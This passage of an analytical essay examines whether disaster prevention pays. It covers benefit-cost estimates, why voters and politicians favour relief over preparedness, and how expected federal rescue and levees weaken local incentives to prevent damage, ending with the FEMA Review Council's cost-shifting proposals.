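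The ratio also depends on the assumed life of the building. The 2018 edition of the study assumed 75 years rather than 50, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *It's Payback Time*. In the example above, that change raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 at a 2% discount rate but makes almost no difference at 7%.

| Measure | Cost | Estimated savings | Overall ratio | Range across hazards |
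|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting current building codes | $1 billion a year | $13 billion a year | 11:1 | 6:1 to 12:1 |
| Building new structures above code | $4 billion a year | $16 billion a year | 4:1 | 4:1 to 7:1 |
| Retrofitting private buildings | $520 billion | $2,200 billion | 4:1 | 2:1 to 13:1 |
| Retrofitting utilities and transport | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 4:1 | 3:1 to 8:1 |
| Federal mitigation grants over 23 years | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6:1 | 3:1 to 7:1 |

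*National Institute of Building Sciences estimates. Annual figures are for one year of new construction and the savings over the life of those buildings.*

The ratio of savings to costs for private retrofits depends on an uncertain estimate of the cost of fire protection. The institute estimates that protecting 2.5 million homes near flammable vegetation would save $430 billion and cost between $53 billion and $240 billion. The overall ratio of 4:1 for private retrofits uses the higher cost, and using the lower cost would raise it to between 6:1 and 7:1.

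The savings also include benefits that are not financial. Federal wind grants, which pay for storm shelters and window shutters among other things, cost $13.6 billion and produce an estimated $70 billion in benefits. About $62 billion of that is the value placed on avoiding deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The remaining $8 billion, for property, insurance, living expenses and business losses, is less than the grants cost. The 5:1 ratio for wind grants therefore does not mean that a dollar spent on them will reduce the later bill for relief and rebuilding by five dollars, though saving lives may be an excellent reason to build shelters. Without the $62 billion in avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress, the ratio for all federal grants would fall from about 6:1 to below 4:1.

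### Average and marginal returns

The best split of a budget depends on what the next dollar would buy, but the institute's ratios are averages. Suppose each additional foot of height for a new house costs $2,000, and the first five feet avoid $20,000, $14,000, $9,000, $5,000 and $2,500 of expected damage. Building all five costs $10,000 and avoids $50,500, a ratio of about 5:1. The fifth foot returns only $1.25 per dollar. A sixth that avoided $1,500 would lose money, but an official who saw only the average might add it anyway.

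The institute dealt with this problem in its estimates for construction above code. For hurricane winds, it raised the standard in each state only until the next improvement would cost more than it saved. The resulting standards have an average benefit-cost ratio of 5:1, but further improvements would not be worth their cost.

Federal grants have a different problem, because FEMA does not choose projects at random. GAO's *Federal Hazard Mitigation* (2026) explains that only cost-effective projects are eligible for the main grant programmes, and that applicants generally have to show this with a benefit-cost analysis. The average therefore leaves out projects that failed the test. Applicants also have reason to be optimistic about their own proposals, and a programme that selects projects by their estimated returns will tend to pick those with overestimated benefits.

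Success stories are even more selective. According to *Mitigation Saves*, Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening a California brewery shortly before the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and the work saved $2 billion. That return of about 180 to 1 is partly due to lucky timing. A fair average would also include every strengthened brewery that has never been through a large earthquake.

Many good projects probably still remain. The institute's estimate of $520 billion in worthwhile private retrofits is more than 400 times the average yearly cost of federal mitigation grants. Even if only a tenth of those retrofits were worthwhile, owners and governments could spend much more before running out of good ones. However, the estimate comes from the same kind of model as the ratios, so it is not independent evidence that the ratios are right.

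### Projected and observed savings

Most of the institute's savings estimates are projections. Studies of what happened after governments acted show less consistent results. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) compares US communities that adopted a flood measure with communities that did not. Helping owners protect their property reduced damage to buildings and their contents by a median of about $7,800 in metropolitan areas. The combined estimate for buying and clearing flood-prone buildings was a reduction of about $200, with a margin of error of roughly $1,100, so the study found no clear effect.

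The result for buyouts depended on which other measures a community had. Buyouts reduced damage by about $6,000 in communities with none of the other measures, and by $2,500 in communities with two of them. In communities that already had a dam programme, damage was about $4,600 higher with buyouts than without. Clearing buildings is unlikely to increase flood damage. It is more likely that some places start buying out homes because they flood badly, and that the comparison did not fully remove that difference. The two reductions still suggest that a measure can be worth less when a community already has other defences, which an average ratio would not show.

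Evidence from Italy is less favourable to prevention as governments deliver it. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) found that the ten provinces with 66% of recorded damage received 8.5% of public funding for flood and landslide defences, although they had 13.2% of the residents. The study also tested whether completing a flood-defence project reduced a municipality's later emergency spending, and found no detectable effect in the annual data. This does not prove that the defences failed, because emergency spending is only a rough measure of damage, but it does not support the hope that prevention soon pays for itself through smaller emergency bills.

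Rare events make such findings difficult to interpret. In the example of the raised house, the severe flood accounts for 43% of the expected savings but has less than a 10% chance of happening in a given decade. A ten-year evaluation would usually miss that flood and understate the project's value, while one that included it would greatly overstate the value. The Productivity Commission found that 10% of Australian disasters caused 80% of insured losses, so a few events can also dominate national results.

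The same problem affects evidence that prevention is working. UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2025* (2025) reports that the number of people killed or missing in disasters fell from 1.61 per 100,000 a year in 2005–2014 to 0.79 in 2014–2023, and credits early warning, preparedness and planning. These probably helped, but part of the fall may be chance, because the first period included Cyclone Nargis in 2008 and the Haiti earthquake in 2010, two of the deadliest disasters of the century.

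Projections of prevention's benefits can also be too low. The *Global Assessment Report* estimates that a person born in 1990 has a 63% chance of meeting what was once a 1-in-100-year flood during a 70-year life, while a person born in 2025 has an 86% chance. The average yearly chance is about 1.4% for the first person and 2.8% for the second. An engineer who used the lower yearly chance for a house that faced the higher one would count only half the benefit of protecting it from that flood.

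### How far this supports moving money

The evidence is strongest for particular measures. Up-to-date codes for new buildings have the highest overall benefit-cost ratio in the institute's study and, by its estimate, add only about 1% to construction costs compared with 1990 standards. They need little public money, so a government can adopt them without cutting its response budget. Flood protection has an estimated ratio of at least 5:1 in every category the institute examined, so it would still be worthwhile if optimistic assumptions or poor delivery made the actual return somewhat lower.

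The projected 6:1 ratio of savings to spending for federal grants would fall to 1.2:1 if only half of the savings were real and agencies completed only 40% of the work they paid for. At 30% completion, the ratio would be 0.9:1, so the grants would save less than they cost. A country that sent new money to the wrong places, as Italy appears to have done, could get an even lower return.

A benefit-cost ratio above 1 also shows only that prevention saves more than it costs, not that it returns more than spending on response. It can justify funding prevention through new taxes or borrowing, but taking money from rescue crews requires an estimate of what those crews would have achieved with it. Some response capacity may have a very high return. UNDRR cites a Global Commission on Adaptation estimate that warnings issued within 24 hours of a hazard can reduce damage by about 30%. The World Bank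 estimates that making infrastructure in developing countries resilient saves $4 for each dollar spent. These figures measure different things, so they can't show which budget should get the next dollar.

The available evidence therefore supports adding money to well-chosen prevention, but gives much weaker support for a general shift of money from response to prevention. It comes almost entirely from floods, storms, earthquakes and fires, which happen often enough for engineers to estimate their probability and damage. There is no comparable record for global catastrophes, so a government cannot use a benefit-cost ratio of 6:1 for raising houses or strengthening roofs to estimate what it would gain by preventing one.

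## Why voters and politicians favour response

Political scientists have often explained low spending on prevention by arguing that voters reward politicians for relief and ignore preparedness. On this view, a government cannot win votes by paying for well-chosen prevention, even if it saves more than it costs. The main evidence comes from a study of US presidential elections. Later surveys found that most Americans want more prevention, so the problem may instead be that voters rarely see it, or that politicians misjudge what voters want.

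### The votes that relief and preparedness win

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with county votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used federal records that listed the county and programme for each payment, and sorted the programmes into relief and preparedness by their official descriptions. Relief included compensation for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood-control works, mitigation grants, firefighter training and hurricane planning, so it covered both mitigation and response capacity.

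Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. For each dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election and 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. The ratio fell mainly because relief grew so quickly, from $5.00 to $68.18 per person, while preparedness rose from $1.41 to $3.55. About $3 of the $3.55 went to fire departments after the attacks of September 11, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Excluding those grants, preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, or about 1 cent per dollar of relief.

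Healy and Malhotra estimated how the vote share of the president's party in each county changed with relief and preparedness spending there over the previous three years. They included a fixed effect for each county, which removes lasting differences such as a coastal location, and one for each election year, which removes national swings. They also controlled for disaster damage and the party's vote share at the previous election. In effect, they tested whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that received more money than usual.

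They measure spending as ln(*s* + 1), where *s* is dollars per person. The coefficient on relief is 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person adds 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or 0.77 percentage points, to the party's share. By their calculation, about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. The coefficient on preparedness, −0.136, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Type of federal spending | Change in vote share | 95% range |
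|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.77 | +0.33 to +1.22 |
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | +0.46 to +1.32 |
| Collective relief, such as clearing debris | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.45 |
| All preparedness | −0.23 | −0.58 to +0.12 |

*Change in the vote share of the president's party, in percentage points, when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person, calculated from the coefficients and standard errors in Healy and Malhotra.*

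Spending on debris removal after disasters won no detectable votes either, so voters may have been rewarding payments to individuals rather than relief in general. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether paying people to elevate their houses would also win votes.

Relief spending does not always protect the incumbent party from losing votes. Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, describes research as deeply divided between studies in which voters punish incumbents for damage and those in which voters reward them for relief. *Disasters and Elections* examines the Mississippi flood of 1927, after which Herbert Hoover personally ran a relief effort of unprecedented size. In the presidential election the next year, his vote share in the affected counties fell by more than 10 percentage points. After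 Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early news coverage of the mishandled rescue influenced voters more than the relief money that followed.

### How much the neglected spending would have saved

Healy and Malhotra argue that ignoring preparedness is expensive for voters. They estimated how a county's disaster damage changed with preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles, holding earlier damage and relief constant. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle over the last three cycles, so a 1% increase would avoid $49.4 million in damage. That increase would require $6.7 million over two cycles, giving a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent within one four-year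 cycle.

Their better-known figure of $15 includes the savings in later cycles. They assumed a 4% annual interest rate and that preparedness works lose 6% of their value a year. Over four years, these rates compound to factors of 1.17 and 1.26, so each cycle's saving is worth about a third less than the one before. The whole series sums to $7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

Both figures are rough. Given the standard error on the 0.105%, the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The calculation of $7.37 also assumes that a 1% increase in spending always raises ln(*s* + 1) by 0.01. The rise is close to that where spending is high, but only about 0.005 where spending is $1 per person, and zero where there is no spending. If the government had spread its preparedness money evenly, at about $2.50 per person over two cycles, correcting for this would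 reduce the saving to a little over $5.

Officials also do not choose counties for preparedness spending at random. They often build flood defences after a flood, and a county that has just had several unusually bad years will tend to suffer less damage in the next few, with or without new defences. Controlling for earlier damage and relief lowered the estimated effect from 0.134% to 0.106%. These controls could not account for every difference between counties, since a county that gets a flood-control project may also be changing its building rules.

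The voting estimates have a similar weakness. Counties received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point the president's party had won there at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that earlier vote, but if officials also sent more relief to places where the party's support was already growing, the relief would appear to win more votes than it did.

Classifying the programmes as relief or preparedness was less of a problem for the main result. Until 1997 much of the relief money appeared under a single heading, "Disaster Assistance", so any mitigation paid for under it counted as relief. The analysis also left out $1.81 billion a year in disaster loans. Grants to fire departments were the most doubtful case, but including them made little difference to the estimates. Dropping any one of the five elections also left the estimated effect of preparedness on votes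 close to zero.

A more serious limitation is that the preparedness budget was small. Without the grants to fire departments, it never averaged more than $1.59 per person over the three years before an election. On the study's logarithmic scale, a rise from nothing to $1 per person equals a rise from $10 to $21, although few voters would notice the first. Larger preparedness budgets won no more votes than smaller ones in the study's data, but this is still weak evidence of how voters would respond if a president spent as much on preparedness as on relief.

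### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why voters might reward relief but not preparedness. People may prefer a private payment to a share in a public good such as a levee. They may not notice preparedness, particularly if reporters cover rescues rather than drainage works. The benefits may arrive so late that another president gets the credit. Even voters who know about a levee cannot see the damage it prevented. Finally, voters may be shortsighted.

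The results for individual payments partly support the first reason. To test the late-credit explanation, Healy and Malhotra looked separately at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which made up about 45% of preparedness spending. These projects won no votes either. That is evidence against the explanation only if voters knew about the projects, and the study had no data on news coverage. The study also did not test whether voters could imagine the damage that a levee had prevented.

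The paper rejects the idea that voters are shortsighted because relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over three years. This suggests that voters remember relief for a few years, but it doesn't show that they care enough about floods twenty years ahead to support preparedness now.

### What voters want when someone asks them

Election results reflect both what voters want and what they know. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) measured preferences directly by asking 2,618 Americans in an online survey to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those given no further information, the median respondent allocated 48% to preparedness.

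Bechtel and Mannino treat the share of money that respondents gave to prevention as a sign of public reluctance because it is below half. Gilens and colleagues see the same figure as support for prevention because the government's actual share is so much lower, at about 6% of the spending that Healy and Malhotra counted. Gilens and colleagues' reading is more relevant to whether voters are an obstacle to more prevention, though a respondent with no opinion might also divide the money roughly in half.

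Living through a disaster made little difference. Respondents who reported the most harm from disasters in the past ten years gave about $0.6 million more to preparedness than those who reported the least, with a margin of error of $1.9 million. County records of damage and injuries did not predict preferences either. The most patient respondents gave about $2 million more than the least patient, a clearer but still small difference.

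Bechtel and Mannino then tested whether people undervalue preparedness because they don't know how well it works. One group read that more investment in preparedness could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they allocated $5.25 million more to preparedness than uninformed respondents, who allocated $44.4 million. A second experiment described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised support by less than 5 points, from about 63 on a scale that ran up to 100. Both effects were in the expected direction but small for such favourable numbers. Better publicity for benefit-cost ratios would therefore probably not change much by itself.

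Gilens and colleagues found much stronger support for prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Before the survey mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief. In a second survey in 2023, most people still put prevention first, although support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points.

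Respondents also rated an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Raising taxes and cutting other programmes to pay for more prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much extra support as doing the same for relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention and by 1.5 with relief. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in real elections. One difference is that every respondent knew what the governor had spent.

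Gilens and colleagues identified 11 disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters in a similar period. One more defeat would have put the rate slightly below that average, and politicians may have put these measures on the ballot when they expected to win, often after a disaster. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the public refuses to pay for prevention.

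### Doubts about whether prevention will work

The survey by Gilens and colleagues described prevention as the government spending money in advance "to prevent a future disaster". A respondent could easily assume that the spending would work. Real voters have to judge a promise to build something, and they may doubt that it will work or that anyone will finish it.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) reports an experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. In face-to-face interviews, people chose between two imaginary parliamentary candidates in each of six rounds. The descriptions randomly varied whether each candidate had tried to prepare for a flood or to provide relief, and whether the effort had worked. Respondents rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, but they valued preparedness that had reduced the damage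 about as much as effective relief. There were also signs that they rewarded preparedness efforts more after several rounds in which such efforts had worked.

Corruption could be one reason for the doubts. Hartmann describes a theoretical model by Gailmard and Patty (2019) in which corrupt politicians can profit from unnecessary preventive works, and voters, who know less about the danger than politicians do, treat spending on prevention as a bad sign. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory game based on a similar worry, in which only the leaders knew the cost of prevention and they could exaggerate it to the citizens who paid. Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explained the doubts in Malawi, and respondents to the American survey did not consider misspent money an especially good reason to prefer relief.

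Doubts about delivery would be more reasonable than a simple dislike of prevention, because a levee that is unlikely to be finished may not be worth funding. Voters who have seen several levees go unfinished may be right to give politicians little credit for announcing another. Malawi has far less capacity to build public works than the United States, so the results from there show that such doubts can matter, but not how common they are among American voters.

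### What politicians believe and what they can gain

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) studied both legislators and voters, and gave the voters figures for their state's disaster spending, the national average and the state's past losses. According to Gilens and colleagues, the average respondent wanted spending on both preparedness and relief to be about six times its current level. The legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. A policy brief on the research, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief. Correcting their beliefs might therefore close only part of the gap. The average respondent also did not ask for a different split, since multiplying both budgets by six would leave preparedness with the same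 share.

Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the American survey, draws a bolder conclusion in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). He tells officials that they are wrong to assume voters will not reward them for prevention, and that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained. The survey supports his claim about a backlash, but his claim about rewards is less certain because the survey's imaginary governor did not have to compete with other news for attention. Even if legislators misjudge what voters want, they may be right to doubt that prevention wins votes.

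Politicians face conflicting incentives even when voters are paying attention. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) models a politician who will lose office if a disaster strikes but may also lose votes for preventing one, because voters who see no disaster may easily decide that the measures were unnecessary. People who have just lost their homes, by contrast, can make specific demands. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials may respond more to such small, vocal groups than to broad support for prevention.

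The evidence suggests that voters favour relief more because of what they can see and believe than because of a settled preference for it. A dislike of prevention would not easily explain the survey answers, the ballot results or the value that Malawians placed on preparedness that worked. If politicians' mistaken beliefs were the whole problem, presidents who spent more on preparedness in a county should have gained votes there, but they did not. The poor visibility of prevention fits both sets of results, although no study has followed the same voters from learning about a real project to voting.

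Voters may reward preventive spending more when it is visible. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the vote share of the Democrats, who held the presidency, changed by 1.9 percentage points more in their favour in the counties with grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive because the counties may have differed in other ways.

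Disasters also draw attention to prevention, but not for long. A year after Katrina, California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 67% support in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the direct benefit. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as the top priority. Building the defences takes much longer than public attention lasts. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still incomplete when Katrina hit.

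## How the expectation of rescue weakens prevention

A town may not build a levee its voters want if the council expects the national government to pay for most of the flood damage. The economist James Buchanan described the general problem in a 1975 essay, *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (reprinted 2025). A kind person will help someone in trouble, and anyone who can count on that help has less reason to stay out of trouble. According to the economics publication ProMarket, Buchanan also thought the arrangement could do lasting harm to the helpers, who needed "strategic courage" to avoid it.

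### A game in two steps

Suppose the river town has a 10% chance of a serious flood over the next twenty years, and the flood would do $100 million of damage. A levee would cost $4 million and prevent all of it. The expected loss without the levee is $10 million, so the country as a whole would gain from building it.

The council moves first and decides whether to build. If the town later floods, the national government decides whether to pay 75% of the damage. In this example, the government considers each dollar of damage left with the town as bad as spending $1.50 of its own money. Refusing aid would then be as bad as spending $150 million. Helping would be as bad as spending $112.5 million, which is the $75 million in aid plus 1.5 times the remaining $25 million, so the government helps.

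The council can foresee this. Without a levee it expects to bear 10% of $25 million, or $2.5 million, which is less than the price of the levee, so it doesn't build. The expected cost to the country is $10 million instead of $4 million, and national taxpayers bear three quarters of it.

If the government could convince the council that it would refuse aid, the town would face the full $10 million and build the levee. But the threat is not credible, because once the flood has come, refusing aid would only make things worse by the government's own standards. *National Flood Insurance Program*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours market-based policies, argues that politicians would have to commit in advance and then hold firm when the public sees pictures of the victims. Relief can also win votes, which makes this even harder.

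In this example, the council will skip the levee if it thinks aid is more than 80% likely. If it is certain that aid will cover 75% of its losses, it gains only from projects with a benefit-cost ratio above 4:1. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates a ratio of about 4:1 for retrofitting utilities and transport, so a town in this position would have almost no financial reason to do that work.

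Private charity can create the same problem even if the government refuses to rescue people. In *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995), a government gives money to poor people who face a possible loss. Some of them may not buy insurance because they expect rich donors to rescue them. Coate proposes that the government give them insurance instead of cash.

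### Who controls the risk and who pays for the damage

Local governments usually decide where people may build, while higher levels of government pay for much of the damage. FEMA's Public Assistance programme helps pay for clearing debris and repairing roads, schools and other public infrastructure. Recipients generally must pay 25% of the cost, but Wharton's *Incentivizing Local Governments to Manage Disaster Risk More Effectively* reports that after major disasters the government often waives this share or covers it with other federal money. *A More Resilient Future*, by the environmental group NRDC, cites a GAO finding that disasters had no significant effect on state finances because federal money paid for most of the recovery.

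These facts show that the incentive exists, but not how much it reduces prevention. Even with federal aid, the town bears much of the loss, including deaths, closed businesses and most damage to private homes, so a real council has more reason to build a levee than the council in the example.

Local governments can even gain by increasing the risk. CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016) quotes Nicholas Pinter of the University of California, Davis, on Sacramento's Natomas neighbourhood. In his view, the levees there were meant to encourage billions of dollars of construction. Developers profited and the city gained tax revenue, while residents and taxpayers across the state and country took on the long-term risk.

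The clearest measurement of such a subsidy comes from wildfires. In *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States*, Baylis and Boomhower (2023) used firefighting accounts to estimate how much more agencies spend on putting out a fire when homes are nearby. They combined this extra cost with the likelihood of fire to calculate the expected subsidy to homes across the western United States. The subsidy can be worth more than 20% of a home's value over time. It rises with fire hazard and falls steeply as housing density increases.

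The subsidy per home depends heavily on density. Suppose a canyon has a 2% chance of fire each year and the presence of homes adds $2 million to the cost of fighting one. The expected extra cost is $40,000 a year. Shared among 10 homes, that is $4,000 each per year, worth $100,000 today at a 4% discount rate. Shared among 200 homes, it is $200 each per year, worth $5,000 today. The owner of an isolated house therefore receives the most help, and neither the owner nor the county that approved the house gets a bill for it. The size of the subsidy is not a measure of how many people built there because of it, since some would have paid the full cost for the view.

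Some evidence suggests that governments do less to protect against disasters when they expect to be rescued. The Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* describes research by the economists Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt on 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They found that past foreign aid reduced recipients' incentives to take protective measures.

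### Whether disaster aid reduces private precaution

Economists have studied households more closely, mostly through flood insurance. They call it charity hazard when people go without insurance because they expect aid. Insurance is only a rough measure of prevention, since it pays for damage without reducing it, but it does show whether people prepare for losses they expect others to cover.

Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021), in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, found that households that expected disaster aid were 25% to 42% less likely to have flood insurance. They used a 2010 survey of property owners near the Gulf Coast and excluded people who might already have received aid, because federal rules require aid recipients to buy insurance. Of the remaining 548 households, 33% had flood insurance and 62% thought they had a reasonable chance of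 a government grant for home repairs. The estimate uses expectations predicted from past aid in the area and the area's political representation, because people who expect aid may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

That estimate is large but fragile. It assumes that past aid and political representation affect insurance only by changing what people expect, but past aid also reflects past disasters, which may affect insurance directly. An earlier analysis of the same survey, by two of the three economists and a colleague, found that people who expected aid were *more* likely to have flood insurance.

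Studies of aid that people actually received find smaller effects. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, examined US insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011. Federal grants to households reduced average coverage the next year by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3%. The grants had no effect on the number of households with insurance, probably because recipients must buy it. Low-interest disaster loans had no systematic effect on either measure.

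*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that counties had 5.2% more flood policies in the year after a federal payout. Either the insurance requirement attached to aid or the memory of the flood could explain much of this increase, so it is weak evidence that people would buy more insurance if aid came without conditions.

Results for physical precautions also conflict. In studies that Landry and colleagues review, New Yorkers in flood-prone areas who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their homes, but German homeowners who expected government help did more to protect theirs. Another German study found that people in flood-prone areas who trusted public institutions and charities to help them bought less insurance but took more physical precautions. Gulf Coast households that expected aid were neither more nor less likely to buy wind insurance.

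The average flood grant in the data Kousky and colleagues used was $2,984, which would repair very little of a flooded house. If people skip insurance because they expect much more, telling them the actual amount might do as much good as cutting the grants. Towns have a better reason to rely on rescue, because federal aid covers most of the cost of repairing public infrastructure.

### How levees attract building

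Prevention can also put more property at risk, even if nobody expects aid. A levee makes the land behind it seem safe, so people build there, and a flood large enough to overtop the levee then does more damage. Researchers call this the levee effect.

Ding, Lin and colleagues, in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023), used a national levee database and about 70 years of US land-use maps to compare urban growth before and after each levee was built. Urban land on the protected floodplains expanded 62% faster after construction, compared with 29% faster in the surrounding counties. The difference shrank over time and has been negative since the late 1970s, which the researchers attribute to laws restricting floodplain development.

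Officials may build levees where they already expect growth, as Pinter thinks they did in Natomas, so the levees did not necessarily cause all the extra building. Even if they did, the increase would rarely cancel their benefits. If urban land grows 62% faster than before, its total area can never exceed 1.62 times what it would have been at the old rate. A levee that cuts the chance of a flood by more than 38% would therefore still reduce expected damage, if a flood does as much damage to each property as before.

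That condition does not always hold, because water can be deeper behind a failed levee than on an open floodplain. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study which found that levees in one district on the Mississippi River system increased the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them, but still prevented $51 million of damage a year across the district. *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025) found that the size of the levee effect varies widely with assumptions about how households respond.

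The levee effect and the Samaritan's dilemma can reinforce each other. Jakarta faces worsening floods as the sea rises, and the government has proposed a sea wall. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) models how developers and residents would respond to it. Because they expect the government to defend the coast, they keep building and living there, and few move inland even in the long run. Incentives to settle inland reduce the problem.

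Rules can also push building to the edge of the regulated area. PreventionWeb's *Flood-risk classifications can drive risky development* reports that 24% of development across more than 2,300 US counties occurs within 250 metres of high-risk flood zones, where the zones' insurance and construction requirements don't apply but buildings may still flood.

### What would change the council's decision

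The obvious remedy is to make the town pay for more of the damage, but its share has to be large enough to change the council's decision. In the example, the council builds the levee only if it expects to bear at least 40% of the loss.

| Federal policy | Town's cost with levee | Town's expected cost without levee | Does the town build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | $4 million | $10 million | Yes |
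| 75% of damage | $4 million | $2.5 million | No |
| All damage, with the local share waived | $4 million | $0 | No |
| 75% of damage above a $10 million deductible | $4 million | $3.25 million | No |
| 55% of damage for towns that did not prepare | $4 million | $4.5 million | Yes |
| 75% of damage and 75% of the levee | $1 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

*Illustrative figures for the river town.*

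FEMA (2017) considered a deductible that would have required states to pay for some of the damage to public infrastructure before receiving federal money for repairs. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Innovative Way to Encourage Disaster Preparedness* explains, a state could have earned credits towards the deductible by taking protective measures in advance. The credits are essential because, with a deductible alone, the federal government would still pay for most of a large disaster. But they would reward prevention best in states that have a disaster almost every year, since a state that faced only a rare catastrophe might wait decades to use them.

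Some states opposed FEMA's proposed disaster deductible outright, while others preferred it to a higher threshold for receiving any aid, according to the National Governors Association's *FEMA Disaster Deductible Concept*. State and local officials argued in a letter published by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL 2016) that FEMA had no legal authority to reduce its share of recovery costs. FEMA never put the deductible into effect.

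A threat to reduce aid to towns that fail to prepare is more credible than a threat to refuse it altogether. In the example, cutting the federal share from 75% to 55% is enough. But the government would still have to enforce the cut after a flood, against a town that had just lost $100 million, and its record of waiving the existing 25% local share gives reason to doubt that it would. Paying part of the cost of prevention avoids this problem because the town receives the incentive before the disaster.

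### The US proposals to shift costs to states

President Trump set up the FEMA Review Council in January 2025 to recommend changes to the agency. In its final report, approved in May 2026, the council proposed raising the damage threshold that FEMA uses when advising the president on whether to declare a major disaster. A declaration makes most federal aid available, and the president can ignore the threshold when deciding whether to issue one.

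The threshold is currently $1.97 of damage per state resident, according to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026). Infobae's *Proponen recortar ayuda federal por desastres y subir el seguro contra inundaciones* (2026) cites an advocacy group's estimate that the change would have raised an earlier threshold of $1.94 to $2.99. For a state of 6 million people, that would be an increase from about $12 million of damage to about $18 million.

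Supporters, including Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, argue that states will do more to protect themselves if they expect less help (WSKG, *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service reports that both GAO and FEMA have found the current thresholds too low.

The higher threshold would do little to reduce moral hazard in large disasters. The council's analysis found that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen below it. The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* puts this at about 16 declarations and $113 million a year. Public Assistance grants totaled about $180 billion over the past five years, according to CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. That is about $36 billion a year, so the change would affect roughly 0.3%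 of the spending. Even if those five years were three times as expensive as usual, the share would be below 1%. The river town's $100 million flood would still qualify for aid in a state of 6 million people, so the town council would have no new reason to build the levee.

Another of the council's proposals, which could improve incentives more, would replace reimbursement of actual repair costs with a lump sum based on measures such as wind speed and flood depth. A town that had strengthened its school against wind would receive the same amount as one that had not, and could keep the savings. Critics quoted by CBS News object that the formula would ignore local construction costs and could leave towns short of money. If Congress made up the difference for the worst-hit towns, it would restore much of the old incentive to rely on rescue. The council also recommended varying the federal share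 to reward states that prepare.

The main objection to shifting costs is that poorer places cannot pay them. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025) examined ten states that had recently suffered major disasters and found wide differences in their ability to respond. Rural and poorer areas particularly struggled, even in well-resourced states. Texas Appleseed's *FEMA Review Council Report* notes that the council has no plan for how states would pay the extra costs, and that most states have no programme to help survivors repair their homes.

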